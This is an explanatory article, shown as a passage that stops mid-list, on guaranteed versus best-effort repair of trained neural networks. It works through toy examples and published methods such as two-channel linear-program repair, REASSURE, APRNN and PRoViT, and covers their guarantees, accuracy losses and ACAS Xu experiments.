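# Guaranteed and best-effort fixes for deployed AI systems

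## What it means to fix a trained network, and what a guarantee covers

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network to remove a known fault. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a large set of numbers, tuned automatically on examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such networks recognize objects in photographs, support medical diagnosis and help steer cars, and all of them make some mistakes. An operator who finds a mistake can make a guaranteed fix, which comes with a mathematical proof that the changed network meets a written requirement, or a best-effort fix, which only tests or experience support.

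SqueezeNet is an image classifier that labels photographs and reports its confidence in each label. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) includes a photograph of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet labels a sea lion with 99% confidence. For their experiments, Sotoudeh and Thakur reduced the network to nine labels. That version correctly labeled 93.6% of ordinary test photographs, but only 18.6% of a set of 752 photographs that commonly fool classifiers of this type. If this version were in service, its operator would want it to label the 752 photographs correctly and keep its 93.6% accuracy on ordinary ones.

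Retraining the network from scratch with the new photographs added takes days or weeks, and the operator may no longer have the original training data. Training it a little further on the new photographs alone, called fine-tuning, is faster, but the network may then make mistakes on inputs it used to get right.

### Why there is no line to edit

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. SqueezeNet has 18 layers and 727,626 adjustable numbers. None of these numbers stands for squirrels, and each affects the answers for many pictures, so nothing in the network corresponds to the faulty line in an ordinary program.

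Sotoudeh and Thakur use a toy network with one input, x, and one output. For inputs between 0 and 2, only two of its units matter. Unit A produces ReLU(x), unit B produces ReLU(x − 1), and the output is B minus A. Between 0 and 1, unit B is off and the output is −x. Between 1 and 2, both units are on and the output stays at −1. Each of these intervals is a linear region, a part of the input space where the same units stay on and the network therefore acts as a linear function. Any network built from ReLUs is piecewise-linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many such regions.

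If the operator changes one weight so that unit B produces ReLU(2x − 1), the output at x = 1.5 rises from −1 to 0.5, which may be what the operator wanted. But unit B now switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, so the output changes for every input above 0.5. At x = 1, for example, it rises from −1 to 0.

The same thing happens in large networks, where nobody can see it on a graph. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that changing a single weight can alter the output across the whole input space. A repair may therefore break correct answers even on inputs far from the faulty one, and a second repair can undo the first.

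### Writing down what counts as fixed

A proof that a network behaves correctly needs a specification, which names a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs for them. The network meets the specification if every input in the set leads to an acceptable output. Nobody can prove that a network "recognizes animals properly", because the phrase doesn't settle which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so for the squirrel photograph the specification is that "fox squirrel" must score higher than every other label.

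A point repair is a fix whose specification covers a finite list of inputs. For the toy network, one such specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The original network produces −0.5 and −1 at these inputs, so it fails both requirements.

The specification for a region repair covers all of the infinitely many inputs in a continuous region. For the toy network, it might require an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network passes at 0.5 and fails everywhere above 0.8, so testing only at 0.5 would miss the fault. Sotoudeh and Thakur also give a more practical example, a network that reads handwritten digits but mostly fails on foggy images. They take a clean image and its foggy copy, and require the same label for every image on the straight line between the two, which means every amount of fog from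 none to the full amount.

Choosing the inputs for a specification takes some care, as a real case suggests. In October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection system, which scans school security camera footage, raised an alert about a Maryland student holding a bag of chips. According to a lawsuit cited in Matthews (2026), *What is Omnilalert?*, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The state's inspector general for education found that the position and angle of the student's hand triggered the alert, The Banner reported. The obvious specification, which would list pictures of chip bags and require "no gun" for each, could easily have missed that trigger.

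It would also have had a worse defect, because a detector that never raises an alarm meets any specification that lists only false alarms. Omnilert also faces a suit over a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville, in which its system allegedly failed to spot the handgun. No court has ruled on the claim. A usable specification for a gun detector must also include pictures of real guns and require an alarm for each of them.

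### Four measures of a fix

Whatever proof comes with a fix, the operator will want to know how the fix changed the network's outputs on inputs outside the specification. Suppose a classifier mislabels animals photographed in snow, and its operator fixes it using 100 of the mislabeled pictures. The operator then runs the old and new networks on 1,000 pictures: those 100, another 100 snow pictures not used in the fix, and 800 pictures without snow.

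| Pictures | Number | Right before | Right after | Went from right to wrong | Went from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, part of the fix | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Snow, not part of the fix | 100 | 20 | 65 | 5 | 50 |
| No snow | 800 | 760 | 744 | 36 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 909 | 41 | 170 |

Efficacy is the share of the inputs used to make the fix that the new network handles correctly. Here it is 100 out of 100, or 100%.

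Generalization is improvement on similar inputs that the fix did not use. Accuracy on the other snow pictures rose from 20% to 65%. The operator often cares most about this improvement, since the next customer will send a new snow picture rather than one of the original hundred.

Drawdown is the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs. On the pictures without snow, accuracy fell from 95% to 93%, so the drawdown is 2 points.

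*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. In the table, that is 41 out of 1,000, or 4.1%. Drawdown understates this damage because it offsets new errors with corrections. Among the pictures without snow, the new network lost 36 correct answers and gained 20, so drawdown reflects only the net loss of 16.

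Overall accuracy leaves out even more. In the table it rises from 78% to 90.9%, so an operator who looked only at that figure would call the fix a success. The same thing happens with real fixes. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that retrains a network on representative failures. On one set of images, the method raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, but 6.59% of the images went from right to wrong. New errors can do more harm than old ones because people have learned to work around the old ones. In the paper's example, a doctor who knows where a diagnostic system tends to make mistakes will rely on that experience after an update and may miss a new kind of mistake.

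### Four claims that share one name

Engineers and vendors use the word "guarantee" for at least four different claims about a repaired network, so a buyer may well mistake one for another.

The narrowest guarantee is that the network is correct on listed inputs. It covers only those exact inputs, so if one is a photograph of a squirrel, a second photograph of the same squirrel is not covered. A guarantee of correctness on a region covers every input in that region, including those nobody has collected or tested, but none outside it.

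Neither claim implies that the network is unchanged elsewhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur repair the toy network to meet the point specification above, and the new outputs at 0.5 and 1.5 are −0.8 and −0.2, as required. But just below x = 1, the output moves from close to −1 to close to −1.6. Their repair for the region specification changes one weight by 0.2 and brings the output for every input between 0.5 and 1.5 into the permitted range. It also changes the output at x = 2, outside the region, from −1 to −0.6.

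Their full-sized experiments had the same result. In four experiments on lists of 100 to 752 photographs, the repaired SqueezeNet provably labeled every listed photograph correctly. But even with the most favorable choice of layer to change, accuracy on about 500 ordinary photographs fell by 1.1 to 5.3 points. The digit reader, which they repaired along 100 lines of increasing fog, lost 2.4 points on clean digits when they changed its second layer. The proofs were sound, but they didn't cover ordinary photographs or clean digits.

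Someone who needs a guarantee that the network is unchanged elsewhere therefore has to get it separately. Fu and Li leave the original network alone and add a small patch network whose contribution drops to zero a short distance outside the faulty region, and they prove that outputs away from that region stay exactly the same. Engineers who shrink a network by deleting weights also want a proof that the smaller network behaves like the original. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of that proof that can cover large parts of the input space instead of small neighborhoods around chosen inputs. Because matching the original network means keeping its mistakes along with its correct answers, the value of such a proof depends on how good the original was.

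The remaining claim is a statistical one, that the failure rate lies below some bound with a stated confidence. An operator might say, with 95% confidence, that the fixed classifier mislabels fewer than 1% of pictures. This doesn't guarantee the result for any particular picture, and it holds only for pictures from the same source as the test sample. Some methods combine a statistical claim with a proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network's average performance on an earlier task stays above a set level after an update. Because the method estimates that average from a finite sample, the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. It also doesn't ensure that the update achieves anything. The paper notes that an update that changes nothing meets its definition of a safe update, provided the network was good enough to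 begin with.

### Proving a method and proving its result

A proof can come before the repair or after it. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove in advance that any network their method returns will meet the specification. Their method turns the repair into a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve exactly. The alternative is to change the network in any way at all and then prove that the result meets the specification. Both approaches give the operator the same guarantee, because it concerns only whether the final network meets the specification, not how its weights were set.

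An operator can easily prove that a fix works on a finite list of inputs by running the finished network on every one. In the SqueezeNet experiments, ordinary fine-tuning also got every listed photograph right, and its result on those photographs was as certain as the linear program's. A guaranteed method is still useful because it finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that corrects every input, or proves that no change to that layer can. When fine-tuning fails, it may only have needed different settings.

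The operator cannot run the network on every input in a region. Fine-tuning the digit reader on sampled points usually got all the samples right, but did not show whether the network was also right between them. To check that, the operator needs a verifier, a program that either proves that a network meets a specification or tries to find an input that violates it. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) studies a loop that runs the verifier, repairs the network on the failures it finds, and repeats. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), the repair step alone guarantees the network's behavior only on the samples used for the repair. With a sound verifier in the loop, the final network is safe on the whole target region if the loop ends, which it may not.

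Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove their guarantee in advance, independently of the repair method. They compute a set of weight settings around the current ones and certify all of them at once. When someone later proposes an update, using any data and any algorithm, the operator replaces the proposed weights with the nearest setting in the certified set.

The proof is about the network's final weights, so it may no longer apply if they change. If the operator later fine-tunes the network to fix another problem, or deletes weights to make it run faster, the operator has to prove the guarantee again for the new network or show that the change stayed within limits that an earlier proof already covers.

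## Proving a fix for a finite list of inputs

An operator can check a fix against a finite list by running the changed network on every input. Finding a fix that passes is harder because the network may have hundreds of thousands of weights. The operator wants a small change to the weights that corrects the output for every listed input at once, or a proof that no such change exists.

### Why solving for new weights is hard

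In the toy network, unit A produces ReLU(x), unit B produces ReLU(x − 1), and the output is B minus A. Suppose the operator wants a higher output at x = 0.5 and may change only B's weight, w, so that B produces ReLU(wx − 1). The output at 0.5 is then −0.5 + ReLU(0.5w − 1). Raising w from 1 to 2 doesn't change the output, because B still produces 0. Above 2, each increase of 1 in w raises the output by 0.5.

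The bend at w = 2 appears because the weight sets both the slope of the output within a linear region and where that region begins. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling. In a large network, one change can switch many units on or off, and each combination of on and off units gives a different formula for the output. The number of combinations can double with every unit that might switch.

Changing several layers at once adds another difficulty, because the new weights in one layer multiply those in the next. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, avoided these products by changing only one layer. They still had to handle the bends, and did so by using a verifier in an unusual way.

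A verifier normally searches for inputs, but in a repair the operator already knows the inputs and needs to find the weight changes. Goldberger and colleagues therefore built a second network that takes the weight changes as its input and computes what the repaired network would output for the listed input. They used the verifier to check whether any change up to a given size would produce the right answer, then varied the limit to get closer to the smallest such change. For a list of several inputs, this method needs one copy of the second network per input.

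Verification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Each extra input on the list makes the problem bigger. The last layer is easier to fix because no ReLU follows it, so the output depends linearly on its weights. If the operator measures a change by the largest change to any single weight, finding the smallest fix is a linear program.

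Goldberger and colleagues tried their method on a network for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They alternated between repairing known failures and trying to prove a safety property over a range of situations, and stopped after several days and three repairs. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite this run as evidence that the method could repair only three points in a few days. That slightly understates the repair step's speed, because the verifier was still working on the safety property when the run ended.

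### Two copies of the network

Sotoudeh and Thakur remove the bend by making two copies of the network, each with its own weights. One copy, the activation channel, determines which units are on, and the other, the value channel, produces the output.

The software first runs an input through the activation channel and records which units are on. It then runs the same input through the value channel, using that record to set each unit on or off. A value unit that is on passes its number through, even if the number is negative, and a unit that is off produces zero. As long as the two copies have the same weights, the pair gives exactly the same output as the original network on every input.

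The repair changes only one layer of the value channel. For each listed input, the same units stay on because the activation channel has not changed, and the numbers entering the repaired layer are also the same. The layer multiplies these numbers by its new weights and adds the results, so its output changes in proportion to the weight change. Later layers only multiply, add, and pass or block numbers according to the record, so the network's final output also changes in proportion to the weight change.

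Doubling the change therefore doubles its effect on the final output, and the effects of changing different weights in the layer add up. This is exact for changes of any size, whereas in an ordinary network it is usually an approximation that works for small changes. *WARP* (2026) uses such an approximation to repair text classifiers at a layer before the last one.

The repair then takes four steps:

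1. For each listed input, compute how much each output moves per unit of change in each weight of the chosen layer.
2. Write every requirement as a linear inequality in the weight changes.
3. Ask a linear-program solver for the smallest change that satisfies all the inequalities.
4. Add that change to the value channel.

For the nine-label SqueezeNet, the correct label must score higher than the other eight on each photograph, so the 752 photographs produce 6,016 inequalities. The unknowns are the weights in the chosen layer.

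### The toy network worked through

The specification is the same as before. At x = 0.5, where the original network outputs −0.5, the repaired network must output between −1 and −0.8. At x = 1.5, where the original network outputs −1, the repaired one must output between −0.2 and 0.

Let a be the increase in A's weight, b the increase in B's weight, and c the increase in B's constant. In the value channel, A produces (1 + a)x when it is on, and B produces (1 + b)x − 1 + c. At x = 0.5, the activation channel has A on and B off, so only A contributes:

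output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

At x = 1.5, both units are on. B produces 0.5 + 1.5b + c, and A produces 1.5 + 1.5a:

output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The requirement at 0.5 holds when a is between 0.6 and 1. The requirement at 1.5 holds when 1.5b + c is between 0.8 + 1.5a and 1 + 1.5a.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measure the size of the change by adding up the individual changes, ignoring their signs. The smallest permitted a is 0.6, which also makes the other requirement easiest to meet, because 1.5b + c then only has to reach 1.7. Each unit of b adds 1.5 to that sum and each unit of c adds only 1, so the smallest change that meets the requirement is b = 1.7 ÷ 1.5 = 1.133 and c = 0. The total change is 0.6 + 1.133 = 1.733.

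| Input | Unit A | Unit B | Output | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | off | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −1 to −0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 | 2.133 × 1.5 − 1 = 2.2 | 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 | −0.2 to 0 |

The proof covers only the two-channel network, so an operator can't rely on it after copying these weights into an ordinary network. There, B would switch on at about x = 0.47 instead of 1. At x = 0.5, B would produce 0.067 and the network would output −0.733, which misses the target.

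Both repaired outputs are at the edge of their permitted ranges because the smallest change moves them only as far as necessary. In a small example from Goldberger and colleagues, the smallest change to the last layer gives the right and wrong labels the same score. An operator should therefore require the correct label to score higher by some margin. The operator may also want to test the repaired network on the whole list, using the hardware that will run it in service, since rounding could make a result at the edge fail.

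Which fix is smallest depends on how the operator measures size. If the aim is to keep the largest single change as small as possible, the answer for the toy network is a = 0.6 and b = c = 0.68. Neither measure counts how many correct answers the fix breaks.

An experiment by Goldberger and colleagues shows how much accuracy a network can lose on other inputs even when a fix changes its weights as little as possible. They trained a digit-reading network to give particular answers to 100 secret images, a technique called watermarking that helps an owner recognize a copied network. For each image in turn, they computed the smallest change to the last layer that would alter the secret answer. The network started with 97% accuracy on ordinary digits. When they minimized the sum of the changes to individual weights, accuracy afterwards averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case. When they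 minimized the largest change to any single weight, accuracy was always between 86% and 88%. Proving that a change is the smallest possible does not establish how much accuracy the network will lose on other inputs, so the operator still has to measure that loss.

### What to do with each result

The solver can return a repair, prove that the chosen layer has no repair, or run out of time. Sotoudeh and Thakur used it to try to repair each of ten layers of SqueezeNet. With lists of 100, 200 and 400 photographs, it found a repair at every layer. With all 752, it found a repair at seven layers, proved that none existed at two, and ran out of time at one.

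After a repair, the operator should test the network on the list and then on unrelated inputs, ideally comparing repairs to several layers. For the list of 752 photographs, repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points, while repairing the worst lowered it by 58.8. The worst layer was also the quickest to repair, at about six minutes, so an operator who accepted the first repair to finish would have chosen the most damaging one. Trying all ten layers one after another took a little over four hours.

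Repairing later layers did less damage in SqueezeNet, but this isn't true of every network. In the three-layer digit-recognition network, repairing the last layer along 100 lines of increasing fog lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 2.4 points for the middle layer.

If a proof shows that no repair exists in one layer, the next step is to try another. The operator should also check the list for contradictions, such as two copies of an image with different labels. Shortening the list may help, but the guarantee will no longer cover the removed inputs.

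The proof rules out only changes to that layer of the value channel. An ordinary network may still be repairable at the same layer, because changing its weights can also switch units on or off. Suppose the toy network must output at most −0.4 at x = 0.25 and at least −0.9 at x = 0.75. In the two-channel version, only A is on at both inputs. The first requirement is met only if a is at least 0.6, and the second only if a is at most 0.2, so no change to this layer works. In an ordinary network, the operator could raise A's weight to 1.6 and B's to 1.8. B would then switch on before x = 0.75, and the outputs would be −0.4 and −0.85, which meet both requirements.

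If the solver times out, the operator does not learn whether a repair exists. More computing time, a shorter list of inputs, or a layer with fewer weights might produce an answer. Solvers handle linear programs efficiently, but a layer can still have too many unknowns to solve for in practice. For this reason, Sotoudeh and Thakur did not try to repair the digit reader's first layer, which connects to all 784 pixels of the image.

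### Networks without linear regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur's point repair works for piecewise-linear networks and for networks with smooth activation functions in place of ReLUs. Their extension to whole regions of inputs works only for piecewise-linear networks.

One such curve is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The activation channel uses the curve as usual. At each unit, the value channel instead uses the straight line that touches the curve at the activation unit's input. If that input is −1, the line passes through tanh(−1), about −0.762, with a slope of about 0.42. Before any repair, the value unit also receives −1, so it produces exactly the same result as the original. If a repair changes the value unit's input to −0.8, the line gives −0.678, whereas the curve would give −0.664.

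The proof still holds despite this difference because, for each listed input, the activation channel picks the same lines before and after the repair, so the output still changes in exact proportion to the weight change. The guarantee applies only to the network that uses those lines. As in the ReLU case, an operator who put the new weights back into the original network would lose the guarantee.

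### Getting back to an ordinary network

The two-channel design may be the biggest practical obstacle. Software that runs neural networks is generally built for one set of weights, and a device maker may not be able to change that software. Running two channels also takes extra computation, though Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the overhead as small. They leave converting a repaired network back into an ordinary one for future work.

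Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the second channel by keeping one set of weights and adding inequalities that stop units from switching on or off at the listed inputs. The linear program then works for an ordinary network.

In the toy example, B must stay off at x = 0.5, which requires 0.5b + c to be at most 0.5. The two-channel solution violates this, since 0.5 × 1.133 is 0.567. By the same measure of size as before, the smallest change is now a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and c = −0.1. The outputs are again −0.8 and −0.2, and the total change rises from 1.733 to 1.9.

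The extra inequalities can rule out good repairs. The weights of 1.6 and 1.8 in the earlier example work only because B switches on at 0.75, so this method would reject them. If the method finds no repair, one may still exist. The method also needs units whose curves have at least some straight pieces, which the two-channel method does not.

Tao and colleagues' method can change several layers, whereas the two-channel method changes one. Changing several layers may correct a fault that changing any single layer cannot, but changing them together brings back the products of unknown weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest either solving that harder problem directly or repairing one layer after another. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) presents 3M-DNN, a tool that repairs known errors by changing more than one layer.

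Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and Tao and colleagues' method can both be extended to whole regions of inputs. But when the specification is a finite list, the proof covers only the inputs on that list.

### Repairing vision transformers

Changing only the last layer avoids most of these complications. No units come after that layer to switch on or off, so the repaired network needs just one channel. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, presents PRoViT, a method that changes only the last layer of image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other.

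Linear programs for fixing the last layer already existed, but they became too large for long lists of images. The classifiers in these experiments choose among 1,000 labels, each with its own set of weights in the last layer, and on every listed image the correct label must score higher than the other 999. The standard program failed on lists of more than 700 images on a machine with 384 gigabytes of memory.

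PRoViT changes only the weights of labels that appear on the list. If the operator lists pictures of street signs and traffic lights, the other 998 labels keep their old scores. For each picture, the correct label's new score must exceed both the highest of those 998 scores and the new score of the other listed label. With four labels on the list, the program has 250 times fewer unknowns than the standard one. On 700 images covering 14 labels, the time fell from nearly eight hours to under four and a half minutes.

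When PRoViT returns a network, it has proved only that the network labels every listed image correctly. If it fails, a repair may still exist, because PRoViT never tries lowering the score of a wrong label that isn't on the list, which might have worked.

In one experiment, PRoViT repaired a model on 2,000 images in about 24 minutes. The images came from only 200 photographs, each with five levels of fog and five of added brightness. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.12 points. On other foggy and brightened photographs with the same labels, which the proof did not cover, accuracy rose by 11.7 points.

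The linear program's speed depends heavily on the number of labels. In another experiment, on a larger machine, Nawas and colleagues spread 2,000 images across 400 labels, and the linear program took 42 hours for one of the transformers. Fine-tuning the last layer until every listed image was classified correctly took 53 seconds. Both results carry the same guarantee on the list, but fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.7 points, compared with 0.12 for the linear program.

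Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers and works poorly on older image classifiers. Their results support this for ResNet152, which lost between 11 and 21 points with the linear program. VGG19, another older design, lost only 1 to 2 points with the same method, although it lost far more with last-layer fine-tuning. The researchers have no explanation for the difference between designs, so an operator with another classifier would have to measure the loss.

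## Proving a fix for a whole region of inputs

An operator can't write a separate inequality for each of the infinitely many inputs in a region, but with a piecewise-linear network they don't need to. The network acts as a linear function within each linear region, so its outputs reach their highest and lowest values at the region's corners. If the outputs at the corners are acceptable, so are all the outputs in between.

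### Why the corners are enough

The toy network's output is unit B, ReLU(x − 1), minus unit A, ReLU(x). The region specification requires this output to be between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original output falls from −0.5 at x = 0.5 to −1 at x = 1 and stays at −1 for larger x.

Fixing only the two ends of the interval doesn't work. Suppose the operator raises B's weight in the value channel from 1 to 1.2. At x = 1.5 the output rises to −0.7, and at x = 0.5 it is still −0.5, so both ends pass. But just below x = 1, B is off, so the output is still close to −1. The graph bends at x = 1, where B switches on, and the worst output can lie at a bend.

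Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore cut the interval at the bend, into pieces from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. On each piece the graph is a straight line, so it stays inside the permitted range if both its ends do. With more inputs, the pieces are flat-sided shapes with more corners, but the argument is the same.

The cuts stay in place during the repair because the activation channel, which decides where units switch, doesn't change. The operator can therefore find all the corners on the original network and treat them as a finite list. As before, a is the increase in A's weight, b the increase in B's weight, and c the increase in B's constant:

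output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

output at 1, approached from the left = −1 − a

output at 1, approached from the right = −1 − a + b + c

output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The input 1 appears twice because a two-channel network's output can jump there. B's value unit may produce a nonzero value at the moment it switches on, so the outputs on both sides of 1 need checking.

The requirement at 0.5 holds only if a is at least −0.2, and the one just left of 1 holds only if a is at most −0.2, so a must be −0.2. With b and c left at zero, the other requirements hold too. Changing A's weight from 1 to 0.8 therefore repairs the whole interval, with outputs of −0.4 at 0.5, −0.8 at 1 and −0.7 at 1.5.

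As with a finite list, a linear program without a solution proves that no change to that layer of the value channel can work.

### ACAS Xu and the number of corners

Real networks have far more linear regions than the two in the toy interval. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired their digit reader along 100 lines of increasing fog, the lines crossed so many regions that the list grew to 16,024 points.

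Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results suggesting that the number of linear regions grows roughly as the number of units raised to the power of the number of dimensions. By this rough estimate, a network with 300 units would have about 300 regions along a line (one dimension), 90,000 across a plane (two dimensions), and more than two trillion in five dimensions.

Five dimensions matter because each neural network in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes five numbers as input. The numbers describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and an intruder, and the network picks one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict". These networks have become a standard test for verification and repair. The one that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired, called N2,9, has seven layers and 13,350 adjustable numbers, so it is far smaller than SqueezeNet.

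The network N2,9 was known to violate a safety property over part of its five-dimensional input space. The software for finding linear regions could handle only two dimensions on a network of this size, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten randomly chosen flat slices that contained violations. The slices produced more than 150,000 corner points. The repair worked only in the last layer, where it took 21 seconds.

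The property allowed either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express an "or", so Sotoudeh and Thakur required, at each corner point, whichever of the two the original network had scored higher. This requirement is stricter than the property, so a repair that meets the original property may still exist in the other layers, where the repair attempts failed.

The proof covers every point on the ten slices. But a flat slice has no volume in a five-dimensional space, so an aircraft in flight will almost never be in a situation that lies exactly on one. The evidence for points off the slices comes only from testing. The repair removed 5,176 of 5,466 other known violations, leaving 290, and broke none of 5,466 sampled points that had been correct.

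Boxes are a natural way to write a specification because each input gets a lower and an upper limit. However, the number of corners doubles with each added dimension. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners and a 16-dimensional box has 65,536. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the number of corners is 237 digits long.

### Patching one linear region at a time

Fu and Li avoid looking for one set of weights that suits every corner. Their patching method, REASSURE, treats each faulty linear region separately, in four steps:

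1. Record which units are on for a faulty input. This gives a list of inequalities that describe the linear region around that input.
2. Solve a linear program for the smallest linear correction that brings every output in the region into range. By rewriting the problem, Fu and Li avoid listing the corners.
3. Build a small support network that produces 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside it.
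4. Use the support network to apply the correction fully inside the region and fade it out at the edge.

The methods in the previous section minimize changes in the weights. Here the size of a change means the largest change in the output, which is closer to what an operator cares about.

Suppose the specification for the toy network covers only the inputs from 1 to 2, where the original output is −1, and requires an output between −0.8 and −0.4. The smallest correction adds 0.2. If the operator sets the patch to fade out over a distance of 0.1, the output is −0.8 at x = 1 and −0.85 at x = 0.95, where half the correction applies. The output is unchanged from x = 0 to x = 0.9, where it is still −0.9.

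Fu and Li prove that, with a steep enough fade, outputs stay the same in every linear region that doesn't touch the patched one. Outputs in neighboring regions may change slightly, but regions that met the specification before the repair still meet it afterwards. The patched network's output also has no jumps, unlike the two-channel network's.

Fu and Li tested REASSURE on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs. The specification required the advisory "strong right" whenever an intruder was near and approaching from the left. The network violated this rule in 87 linear regions, and REASSURE patched all of them in about 2.5 seconds. Accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, compared with 85.6% after a two-channel repair of the first hidden layer. Fu and Li also checked 79 linear regions covered by the mirror-image rule, for intruders from the right, and the patches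 caused no violations there.

The patches make the network bigger. On HCAS, each patch added an average of 66 parameters to a network of about 3,000, so 87 patches nearly tripled its size. Image classifiers grow much more because each patch connects to every pixel. Tao and colleagues calculate that one patch adds 164,851 parameters to a digit classifier that has 89,610. When they patched 500 linear regions of a larger digit classifier, it grew from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image.

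In Tao and colleagues' tests on lists of foggy images, REASSURE's patches neither lowered accuracy on clean digits nor raised it on new foggy ones. A table that stored the right answer for each listed image would have done the same. The linear regions in an image classifier are so small that a new foggy digit falls outside the patched ones.

Tao and colleagues also describe cases in which the guarantee fails. If two listed inputs in one linear region need incompatible corrections, the REASSURE software returns a faulty network without a warning. If neighboring regions have different requirements, the patched network can violate both along their shared boundary. Fu and Li's proofs assume one requirement that applies to whole linear regions, so an operator with several requirements should run a verifier on the patched network.

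### Forcing a region into one linear piece

APRNN, the method Tao and colleagues use for finite lists, also handles regions. It requires each unit to be in the same state, on or off, at every corner of the region. The unit is then in that state throughout the region, so the whole region lies within one linear region of the repaired network. The operator needs only the corners of the specified region and can ignore the linear regions of the original network.

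In the toy example, B must be off at both 0.5 and 1.5 or on at both. If B is off, the output is −(1 + a)x. To meet the requirement at 0.5, 1 + a must be at least 0.8, but to meet the one at 1.5, it must be at most 0.533, so no repair exists in this case. If B is on, the smallest change raises its constant by 0.5, so B produces ReLU(x − 0.5). The output is then −0.5 across the whole interval.

This repair changes the weights by a total of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the two-channel repair, but it works in an ordinary network. APRNN uses a reference input to decide which units should be on, so if a run fails, the operator can try a different reference input.

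In a deeper network, APRNN first adjusts the early layers so that they act linearly on each specified region, then moves on to later layers, and finally corrects the outputs.

Repair time depends heavily on how many corners the region has, which isn't always related to the number of input values. In one experiment, Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 and rotated each to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees. For each original image, the specification covered every blend of its seven rotated versions, a region with only seven corners even though each image has 784 pixels. The repair took 59 seconds, and accuracy on clean digits rose slightly.

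However, a blend of two rotated images is a double exposure, not an image rotated to an angle in between, so the proof covers the blends but not the intermediate rotations. Tao and colleagues tested the same five digits at every whole degree from −30 to 30. The fix raised accuracy from about 36% to 99.3%, but some rotations still failed.

On ACAS Xu, APRNN could handle all five input dimensions. Tao and colleagues first repaired the network N2,9 on 24 small boxes that contained violations. The repair also removed all 169,625 other violations they tested. But it made the network unsafe at about 1.7 million (0.6%) of the about 284 million sampled points where it had been safe.

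They then repaired the network over the entire valid input space for the five safety properties that apply to it. They divided the space into 27,600 pieces, and the repair took 102 seconds. The repaired network provably meets all five properties throughout that space, so it cannot have the kind of new violations that appeared after the smaller repair.

Boxes with more dimensions remain a problem. When Tao and colleagues let 16 pixels of a digit image vary independently, the repair had to handle 65,536 corners and took 13,193 seconds (more than three and a half hours).

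### Repair, verify, split and repeat

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ProRepair, a tool that changes the network, uses a verifier to try to prove the fix, and splits the region wherever the proof fails. This method avoids listing corners.

The toy network shows why splitting helps. Suppose A's weight is 0.8, as in the two-channel repair. The operator can use this weight in an ordinary network too, because A stays on for every positive input and B's input doesn't depend on A. For inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, B may be on or off. The verifier avoids following both cases by replacing B's bent graph with two straight lines, one never above the graph and one never below it.

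The verifier can use B's own input, x − 1, as the lower line. This gives a lower bound on the output of (x − 1) − 0.8x, or 0.2x − 1, which can be as low as −0.9. The specification allows nothing below −0.8, so the proof fails even though the network is correct. If the verifier splits the interval at x = 1, B is off throughout the left half and on throughout the right half, so the straight lines match its graph exactly. The bounds become −0.8 to −0.4 on the left and −0.8 to −0.7 on the right, and both halves meet the specification.

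Bounds of this kind can fail to prove that a correct network is correct, but they never prove that a faulty one is. They also work for smooth activation functions such as tanh, because a verifier can bound those above and below with straight lines too. ProRepair therefore doesn't need a piecewise-linear network.

The loop runs as follows:

1. Compute bounds on the outputs for each box of inputs in the specification.
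2. In each box without a proof, use the bounds to pick the input that looks worst. Run the network on it, and keep the input if the network really gets it wrong.
3. Adjust the network until it handles all the collected inputs correctly.
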